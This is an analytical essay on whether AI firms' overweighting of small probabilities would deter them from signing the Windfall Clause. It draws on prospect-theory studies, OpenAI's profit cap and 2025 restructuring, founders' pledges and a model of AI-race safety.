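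Insensitivity to probability can lead managers either to neglect a windfall or to give it too much weight. They will neglect it if none of their scenarios includes it, but if one does, they may treat it as a serious prospect without asking whether its chance is 1% or 10%. Managers at a firm trying to build AI with broadly human-level abilities probably have such a scenario, so the neglect that is common elsewhere may be less common there.

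They may also overestimate the chance of a windfall. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that decision-makers forecast too optimistically because they treat each problem as unique and rely on their own plans, neglecting how similar plans have turned out. A founder who reasons this way would overestimate the chance of a windfall, and therefore the cost of the Clause, even if they weighted their estimate correctly. Treating each problem as unique also makes people too cautious about individual gambles, because they forget that gains and losses partly cancel out over many decisions.

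### Why prospect theory is hard to apply to firms

Management researchers have used prospect theory in more than 500 articles. But Bromiley and Rau (2022), in *Some Problems in Using Prospect Theory to Explain Strategic Management Issues*, find that research on company strategy usually uses the theory's claim that people treat gains and losses differently and ignores its other half, decision weights. These articles therefore offer little help in finding out whether firms overweight small probabilities.

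Applying the whole theory to firms would be difficult. In the original experiments, researchers told people the odds and chose the reference point for them. A firm has to estimate the odds, and its managers might measure success against last year's profits, a rival's profits or survival. Most of their choices could also end in a gain or a loss. Loss aversion makes people especially cautious about such gambles, and this can hide any effect of the decision weights.

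Discussion can push a group's members towards a more extreme position than they held individually. Bromiley and Rau describe research in which the direction of this shift depended on how the group saw its task. Groups that tried to estimate the chance of failure tended towards pessimism, while groups that asked how much risk was acceptable tended towards taking risks. A board might therefore respond differently to the questions "How likely is a windfall?" and "Can we accept this promise?"

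Pay can also produce behavior that looks like a bias. If a firm punishes managers for missing a target but gives them little extra for beating it by a wide margin, the managers have good reason to take risks when they are behind and avoid them when they are ahead. Such managers have little personal stake in a windfall and might readily sign away part of it, whereas a founder with a large shareholding would have far more to lose by doing so.

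### Professionals who overweight

Insurers are a useful test because their job includes pricing rare losses. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, asked professional actuaries, among others, to price insurance. They charged more to insure an unlikely loss when its probability was ambiguous than when it was well established. Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues (1995), in *Ambiguity and Underwriter Decision Processes*, put similar questions to underwriters, the staff who decide which risks an insurer takes on. When both the probability and the size of a loss were uncertain, underwriters wanted roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times the premium they would charge for a well-understood risk.

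An insurer can have sound reasons for charging higher premiums. One earthquake can produce thousands of claims at once, so the insurer must hold enough capital to cover them. An underwriter may also fear blame for a large loss more than for a lost sale. The higher premiums show that professionals don't always go by expected cost, but they don't isolate the effect of decision weights.

Companies outside insurance can overreact too. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do Managers Overreact to Salient Risks?*, found that American firms close to an area struck by a hurricane increased their cash holdings and mentioned hurricane risk more often in their reports to investors, although their own risk hadn't changed. The effect faded with time. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies calculate correctly, because the firms were making decisions with real money. But it fits a temporary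 overestimate of the risk better than a stable tendency to overweight a known probability. The hurricane was also a frightening loss that had just happened nearby, whereas an AI windfall would be a gain of a kind nobody has seen.

Experience helps professionals most when they know the odds. In *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) asked professional options traders to price two kinds of gamble. When the traders knew the probabilities, they priced the gambles at their expected value. When the outcome depended on future share prices, they gave too much weight to changes that made an impossible gain possible or a possible gain certain. Fox and colleagues attributed this to how the traders judged probabilities. A board considering the Clause is in the second situation, because no one can tell it the odds of a windfall.

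### Selling long shots to staff and investors

A firm that weighs probabilities correctly can still profit from people who don't. In *Probability Weighting and Employee Stock Options*, Spalt (2013) found that riskier firms grant more stock options to ordinary employees. This is puzzling if employees dislike risk, because they should then want more cash from a risky firm. Spalt showed that prospect theory could account for the pattern, because employees who overweight a small chance of a large gain will accept options in place of pay that would cost the firm more. However, risky firms are often short of cash and keen to keep their staff, so they might offer options even if employees weighed probabilities correctly.

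*Incentive contracts when agents distort probabilities* (González-Jiménez, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment on lottery-like pay. Some people earned a fixed rate for each unit of work. Others had a 10%, 30% or 50% chance that their pay would depend on their work at all, with a higher rate to keep the employer's average cost the same. People with the 10% chance outperformed those on the fixed rate, while people with a 30% or 50% chance did not.

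The weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 come close to predicting this. Suppose that instead of 10 cents per unit, a worker has a 10% chance of earning $1 per unit. The expected pay is the same, but a 10% chance gets a weight of 18.6%, so the offer feels like almost 19 cents. A 30% chance gets a weight of about 32%, so the advantage nearly disappears. González-Jiménez also measured each participant's own weights and found that they fully explained the better performance at 10%. He traced the effect to people having trouble telling probabilities apart rather than to optimism. That makes it less certain that the effect would last among experienced staff who have time to think about their pay.

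When AI firms give employees shares or options, they are also paying them with a small chance of a large gain, and the Windfall Clause would reduce the gain that makes these attractive. For example, an employee's shares might be worth $10 million after a windfall that has a 1% probability. If the Clause reduced that value by 9.8%, the employee's expected loss would be $9,800. An employee who gave the windfall a weight of 5.5%, as the 1992 formula suggests, would value the loss at about $54,000. The Clause might still help with recruitment, but the firm would have to weigh that benefit against making its shares less attractive to some employees. Investors in start-ups could react in the same way.

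### Promises that bind only in extreme success

Some businesses already make promises that cost them nothing unless they do extremely well. O'Keefe and colleagues note that when American local governments subsidise a private sports arena, they sometimes require the team's owner to share the proceeds of a windfall sale. The contract is binding and the owner bears the cost. But the owner gets a subsidy immediately, so could agree without misjudging the odds of a windfall. A signatory to the Windfall Clause would get only goodwill and any benefits that follow from it.

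Political pressure can also persuade a firm to give money away after a windfall. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

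**OpenAI.** The closest an AI firm has come to the Clause is probably the profit cap that OpenAI adopted in 2019. OpenAI had been a nonprofit and needed capital, so it created a partnership in which outsiders could invest. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and profits beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. The cap was harsher than the Clause at the top because it took all further profits instead of at most half, but it depended on each investor's return and not on the firm's share of GWP.

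Investors bore the cost of OpenAI's cap on returns, and the partnership's terms bound them to it. Their acceptance is weak evidence of how they weighed small probabilities. They may have calculated that returns above the cap were too unlikely to matter, or neglected those returns. They may also have overweighted the chance of success, since a hundredfold return could still make an unlikely bet attractive. OpenAI was moving from a structure that paid investors nothing to one that offered them large returns, so they accepted the cap as a condition of entry and gave up no profits they already had a right to.

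The cap lasted six years, until October 2025, when OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Built to Benefit Everyone* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The stake implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company, so the warrant would pay out only if that value rose above about $5 trillion, not counting any new shares.

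The warrant resembles a variant of the Clause that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested, in which a nonprofit receives new shares once a firm's profits or market value pass a threshold. The other shareholders would bear the cost, because the new shares would dilute theirs. Unlike a statement of good intentions, a warrant gives its holder a legal claim. But the foundation received this warrant in a settlement that ended its claim to all profits above the caps, so the shareholders exchanged one contingent obligation for another. Their agreement doesn't show that they would have accepted the warrant for goodwill alone.

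Very large returns were much easier to imagine when the cap ended in 2025 than they had been in 2019, so the cap's expected cost to investors had risen. They had good reason to want it removed even if they weighed every probability correctly, and the parties could renegotiate it. A Windfall Clause would be vulnerable to the same pressure unless the body entitled to the donations had both the power and a reason to refuse to release the signatory.

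The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Fortune reported when the company filed to go public in October 2026. Only the founders bear the cost of these pledges. They can also give the shares away without losing the majority vote they hold through a separate company.

Such pledges vary in legal force. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise more than half of their wealth, is not binding, but Founders Pledge binds entrepreneurs to donate part of what they earn when they sell their shares. Even a binding pledge by Anthropic's founders would not bind Anthropic, and it would cover their equity, which is already valuable, whether the company does moderately or spectacularly well. The pledges are evidence that the founders are generous, or want to appear so, but we can learn almost nothing from them about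 how the founders weigh a 1% chance.

**Signatures.** No firm is publicly known to have signed the Windfall Clause. Yelizarova's *Windfall Trust* describes a trust that could receive the money. Its assets would belong to all of humanity, and it would pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people. The project is still working out the legal questions and how to govern the trust and distribute its funds.

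The lack of signatures would be better evidence if firms had turned down a finished contract. O'Keefe and colleagues offered illustrative rates and did not settle who would receive the money, so a firm could not have signed the proposal as published. A board might have overweighted the chance of having to pay, but it might equally have expected too little goodwill in return, objected to the terms, or never discussed the idea.

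## Whether overweighting small probabilities undercuts the argument

A critic can accept that the Windfall Clause has a low expected cost and still doubt that firms will sign it. Suppose directors weigh a 1% chance of having to pay as if it were 5%. The promise then feels about five times as expensive as it is, and the goodwill it earns may be enough to justify the expected cost but not the cost the directors perceive. Expected cost would therefore be a poor guide to what firms will do.

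The objection is about whether firms would sign. If overweighting small probabilities is a mistake, a firm that refuses because of it passes up a good bargain, but it still refuses. How much this matters depends on how expensive the promise feels to the firm and on whether overweighting also makes the benefits of signing look bigger.

### Four ways to feel the same promise

In a single year of the earlier example, a firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion, in which case it would owe $488 billion. If we ignore the delay before any payment, a board that goes by expected value would see this as a cost of $4.9 billion, while one that neglects the windfall would see no cost.

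Prospect theory gives two more answers, because the board might see the donation either as a smaller gain or as a loss. If it sees a smaller gain, the Clause shrinks a possible prize from $5,000 billion to $4,512 billion. With the value formula and decision weight from 1992, the steps are:

- value of the full prize: 5,000^0.88 ≈ 1,799.3
- value of the reduced prize: 4,512^0.88 ≈ 1,643.8
- difference, multiplied by the weight for a 1% chance of a gain: 155.5 × 0.0553 ≈ 8.6
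- sure gain with the same value: 8.6^(1/0.88) ≈ 11.5

A sure benefit of about $11.5 billion would therefore make up for the promise. With overweighting alone, the figure would be $27 billion (5.5% of $488 billion). Diminishing sensitivity lowers it, because the last half-trillion dollars of an enormous prize matters less than the first.

If the board sees the donation as a loss, loss aversion applies as well:

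- value of the loss: 2.25 × 488^0.88 ≈ 522
- multiplied by the weight for a 1% chance of a loss: 522 × 0.0397 ≈ 20.7
- sure gain that offsets it: 20.7^(1/0.88) ≈ 31

| How the board treats the promise | Sure benefit that would offset it |
|---|---|
| Neglects the windfall | $0 |
| Goes by expected value | $4.9 billion |
| Prospect theory, donation as a smaller gain | $11.5 billion |
| Prospect theory, donation as a loss | $31 billion |

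Loss aversion accounts for most of the gap between the last two rows. Without the factor of 2.25, a benefit of only about $12.5 billion would offset the loss. So the cost a board feels depends on both how heavily it weighs a 1% chance and whether it thinks of the donation as a loss.

These numbers are rough because the parameters come from small laboratory gambles and the formula is unreliable for a probability of 1%. They also depend on how the question is asked. If the question is how much less the board would accept for its whole chance of a windfall, the smaller-gain version gives about $18 billion instead of $11.5 billion. The directors also would not pay the $488 billion personally.

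Even so, overweighting has a moderate effect compared with the date of the windfall. Prospect theory multiplies the expected cost by between 2.4 and 6.4, which raises the corrected present cost from $1.08 billion to between $2.5 billion and $6.9 billion. Moving the windfall from 41 years away to eight raises the same $1.08 billion to $25 billion without any overweighting.

### Benefits now and benefits after a windfall

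The firm begins to gain goodwill and recruit more easily when it signs, whether or not a windfall ever comes. Overweighting the small chance of a windfall doesn't make these benefits look larger, so the objection applies in full to them.

Protection from taxation or expropriation is different, because the firm needs it only if it earns a windfall. A board that exaggerates the chance of having to donate should exaggerate the chance of needing protection by the same factor. Let *G* be the value of the immediate benefits, *D* the donation, *A* the value of the protection and *w* the weight that the board gives to a windfall. If we ignore diminishing sensitivity and loss aversion, the board should sign when

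G > w × (D − A)

If the protection is worth as much as the donation, the two cancel and the weight makes no difference. If it is worth more, overweighting makes signing more attractive. If it is worth less, overweighting magnifies only the shortfall. Suppose signing would reduce the chance of governments seizing $1 trillion from a windfall firm from 50% to 20%. That protection is worth $300 billion, which leaves a shortfall of $188 billion. To justify signing, the immediate benefits would have to exceed $1.9 billion for a board that goes by expected value, and about $10 billion for one that gives a 1% chance a weight of 5.5%.

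Nobody knows how much protection the Clause would provide. O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to work best abroad, since a country that nationalised a firm committed to sharing its profits worldwide would anger other countries. They also tentatively suggest that a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should replace the donation, so that a signatory wouldn't pay twice, with an independent body judging which taxes qualify. But they acknowledge that signing could backfire if politicians conclude that the firm expects to become colossal and single it out for nationalisation. In that case *A* could be negative, and overweighting would weaken the case for signing in two ways.

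The weights also cancel only if the board sees both sums the same way. If it sees the donation as a loss and the avoided tax as a gain, then under the 1992 formulas the avoided tax must be about 1.7 times the donation, or $840 billion, to balance it. If it sees both as losses, they balance when they are equal.

The wording of the question may determine which comparison the board makes. *Prospect Theory* reports that people generally discard whatever the options have in common, so their preferences can change when the same choice is presented differently. A board asked "If we earn a windfall, would we rather have promised a tenth of it or nothing?" can set the probability aside, while one asked "Should we promise to give away $488 billion?" has only the donation to think about.

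But professionals don't always ignore what two options share. Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones share index. In one problem, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that could pay $75,000, $25,000 or nothing. A second problem removed the $25,000 that both options paid if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, and 77% then preferred the option that could pay $75,000. The change affected both options equally, but the first was no longer certain to pay.

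### A safer race as a reason to sign

Protection from disaster could benefit firms much more than protection from tax. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue that the Clause would make a race to build very powerful AI safer for the firms in it. They extend a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy everything the firms were competing for.

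How much safety a firm gives up depends on how much it minds losing. In the model, this is enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a rival's victory is as good as one's own, to 1, where it is as bad as disaster. When the firms know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The race is therefore dangerous when the lead is small and the firms strongly dislike losing.

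The Clause makes winning and losing more alike, because part of the prize goes to causes that the losers value too. Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner donates, and *d* how bad a firm considers that donation, on the same scale as enmity. The prize is then worth 1 − *td* to the winner instead of 1, and enmity falls to

e × (1 − t) / (1 − td)

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity (*e*) is 0.5 and *d* is 0.4. Without the Clause, the winner's safety is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the winner must donate 80% of the prize, enmity falls to about 0.15, which is less than the lead, so the winner can be completely safe.

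| Share of the prize donated | Winner's safety | Winner's expected payoff | Expected payoff of each loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 9.8% | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The winner does better by giving away most of the prize, because it is far more likely to have a prize at all. But the benefit nearly disappears in the middle row, which uses the share that a firm with $5 trillion of profits would donate under the published rates. In this example, the model supports a much stronger Clause than the illustrative one from O'Keefe and colleagues.

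The probability of a windfall doesn't appear in the table. Neither the donation nor the disaster can happen unless the race produces very powerful AI, so a firm that sees a 1% chance of such AI scales down every payoff by the same factor. Bova and colleagues conclude that if signing makes a firm better off, it does so however likely the firm thinks very powerful AI is.

A decision weight cancels in the same way if the board applies it to the race as a whole, but not if the board first multiplies the probabilities together. A 1% chance of the race and a 40% chance of surviving it give a 0.4% chance of the prize, which has a weight of 3.3% under the 1992 formula. With the 80% donation, the chance rises to 1% and the weight to 5.5%, but the prize is worth 68% as much. Signing is still worth more, by about 15% instead of 70%.

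The result also depends on some demanding assumptions. Every competitor has to sign, and Bova and colleagues propose that the Clause take effect only when all have signed. The firms must trust the winner to pay. A disaster must wipe out all the firms' gains equally, and it must be impossible for a firm to earn a windfall without risking disaster. Nvidia's profits already suggest that a company could get rich from AI without building the dangerous system itself.

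The firms must also not dislike the donation too much. In the main example, two firms don't yet know who is ahead, and both would gain from pledging the whole prize as long as they consider the donation no more than about 40% as bad as disaster. More competitors make the race more dangerous, so firms would accept a donation they dislike even more. But a firm that knows it is far enough ahead to be completely safe without the Clause gains nothing from signing and has to pay the donation.

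### Promising before and giving after

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that early promises make people more generous, partly because of loss aversion. They rely on five experiments by Kellner, Reinstein and Riener (2018), in *Ex-ante Commitments to “Give if you Win” Exceed Donations After a Win*. The 1,363 participants were mostly students in Britain and Germany, and the prizes were small, such as a £10 voucher or a €7 bonus. The researchers asked some people to promise a donation if they won, and others to donate once they had won.

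On average, people who promised beforehand committed about 17% of the prize, while winners gave about 14%. Those who promised beforehand were also 23% more likely to give anything. They committed more on average in all five experiments, but the difference varied. Among British adults who weren't students, they committed 19% of the prize on average, while winners gave 10%. In the two largest student experiments, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

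One group of 80 people had only a 10% chance of winning, the closest any experiment came to the Clause. They promised about 60% more than winners gave. People with a 50% chance promised 95% more, but the experiment was too small to show whether the two groups really differed. The lower probability at least didn't remove the effect.

Loss aversion could explain the result if people's reference point is what they expect to have. Someone with a 50% chance of £10 expects £5 on average, so if they promise to give £2 after a win, they would still have more than they expected. Once they have won, the £10 is theirs, and giving up £2 feels like a loss. The same reasoning suggests that a board with a 1% chance of $5 trillion would see the donation as reducing a gain, which favours $11.5 billion over $31 billion. A founder who already counts on a windfall would be closer to the higher figure.

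Another explanation is signalling. A promise shows others, or the donor, that the donor is generous, but it costs nothing if the prize never comes, so a convincing promise may have to be larger than a convincing gift. Kellner and colleagues found their results consistent with both explanations, though they note that signalling should have produced even larger promises at a 10% chance than at 50%, and they saw no sign of that. An earlier version of the research, *Giving and Probability* (2015), had favoured signalling, because men in the laboratory gave more whenever it was uncertain that the researchers would collect the donation, even if the men already knew their income. The results count against the idea that winners give more because they are in a good mood. But they don't establish loss aversion as the cause, so O'Keefe and colleagues go further than the evidence when they cite it as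 a cause.

The experiments are more useful on overweighting. Christine Exley had found earlier that people use risk as an excuse to give less. Kellner and colleagues point out that this excuse shouldn't work for a promise to give after a win, because the donor's money and the charity's money depend on the same event. The probability of winning doesn't change how much the donor keeps for each pound the charity gets.

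Results from experiments with a £10 voucher may not apply to company boards. The participants promised their own money and learned the outcome almost at once, whereas directors would commit shareholders' money for decades. Kellner and colleagues call for tests with higher stakes. Even in the experiments, about half of the people asked beforehand promised nothing. The research gives a reason to ask firms before a windfall rather than after one, but it doesn't show that most would agree.

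### Which error is likelier

No company has experienced an AI windfall, and people usually give too little weight to rare events they haven't experienced. But boards would learn about the windfall from a description, without an agreed probability, and both of these conditions tend to make people give an unlikely event more weight.

Whether overweighting small probabilities undercuts the argument probably depends on the firm. At a large company with many businesses, the Clause might go to the staff who handle charitable giving, and they could approve it without thinking much about a windfall. At a company founded to build very powerful AI, the windfall is part of the plan. Tversky and Kahneman cite research in which people often preferred to bet on an event in their own field of competence over a chance event they considered equally likely, even though the odds of the first were vaguer. Founders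 who feel they understand AI may be drawn to a bet on its success in the same way, and would be reluctant to give up part of the windfall for little in return.

Overweighting is therefore most likely at the firms whose signatures matter most. Those firms may also have good reasons to put the chance of a windfall well above 1%, so if one refused to sign, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether it was overweighting a small chance or correctly weighing a larger one.

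### The cost of relying on neglect

A board that ignores the windfall would sign the Clause for almost any benefit, but without having accepted the cost. This is a problem for the Clause's supporters, because when the windfall begins to look real, the firm will find that it owes hundreds of billions of dollars it never weighed, and by then the donation will feel like a loss.

Experiments on small pledges give mixed evidence about whether people keep their word. In one of the five experiments, Kellner and colleagues gave 30 winners an unexpected chance to change their promises, and none of them reduced the amount. In another, winners had to make the payment themselves, and only 12 of 20 did. Kellner and colleagues also cite work by James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia in which nearly half of the students who had pledged $5 backed out a week later.

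A windfall firm would have far more to gain by backing out, and more power to do it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether it might move profits to a related company that hadn't signed, or sell its AI to an outsider. They answer that the contract could cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries, and that the price of any sale would count as profit. They don't claim to have closed every loophole, and they acknowledge that the firm, as one of the most powerful organisations in the world, might bribe or threaten the people enforcing the contract.

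The race model offers only limited reassurance. Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to leave the Clause during the race, because leaving would bring back the danger, though the leader would like to weaken the Clause. After the race, the winner has already benefited from the safer competition, and the Clause only costs it money.

The small payments that begin at 0.1% of GWP could help. O'Keefe and colleagues included them partly because a firm that has paid for years would struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound. The payments would also make a firm that had neglected the windfall notice the Clause while the sums were still small.

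Neglect also weakens the Clause in court, because the business judgment rule protects only informed decisions. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 case that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with too little information. Directors who never considered what the Clause would cost after a windfall could hardly defend signing it by citing its low expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues think procedural rules would make the Clause hard to challenge long after signing, so the greatest danger would come from shareholders who object early. A board could protect itself by recording its estimates of the payment's probability, date and size when it signs, but it would then have to consider the cost it had been neglecting.
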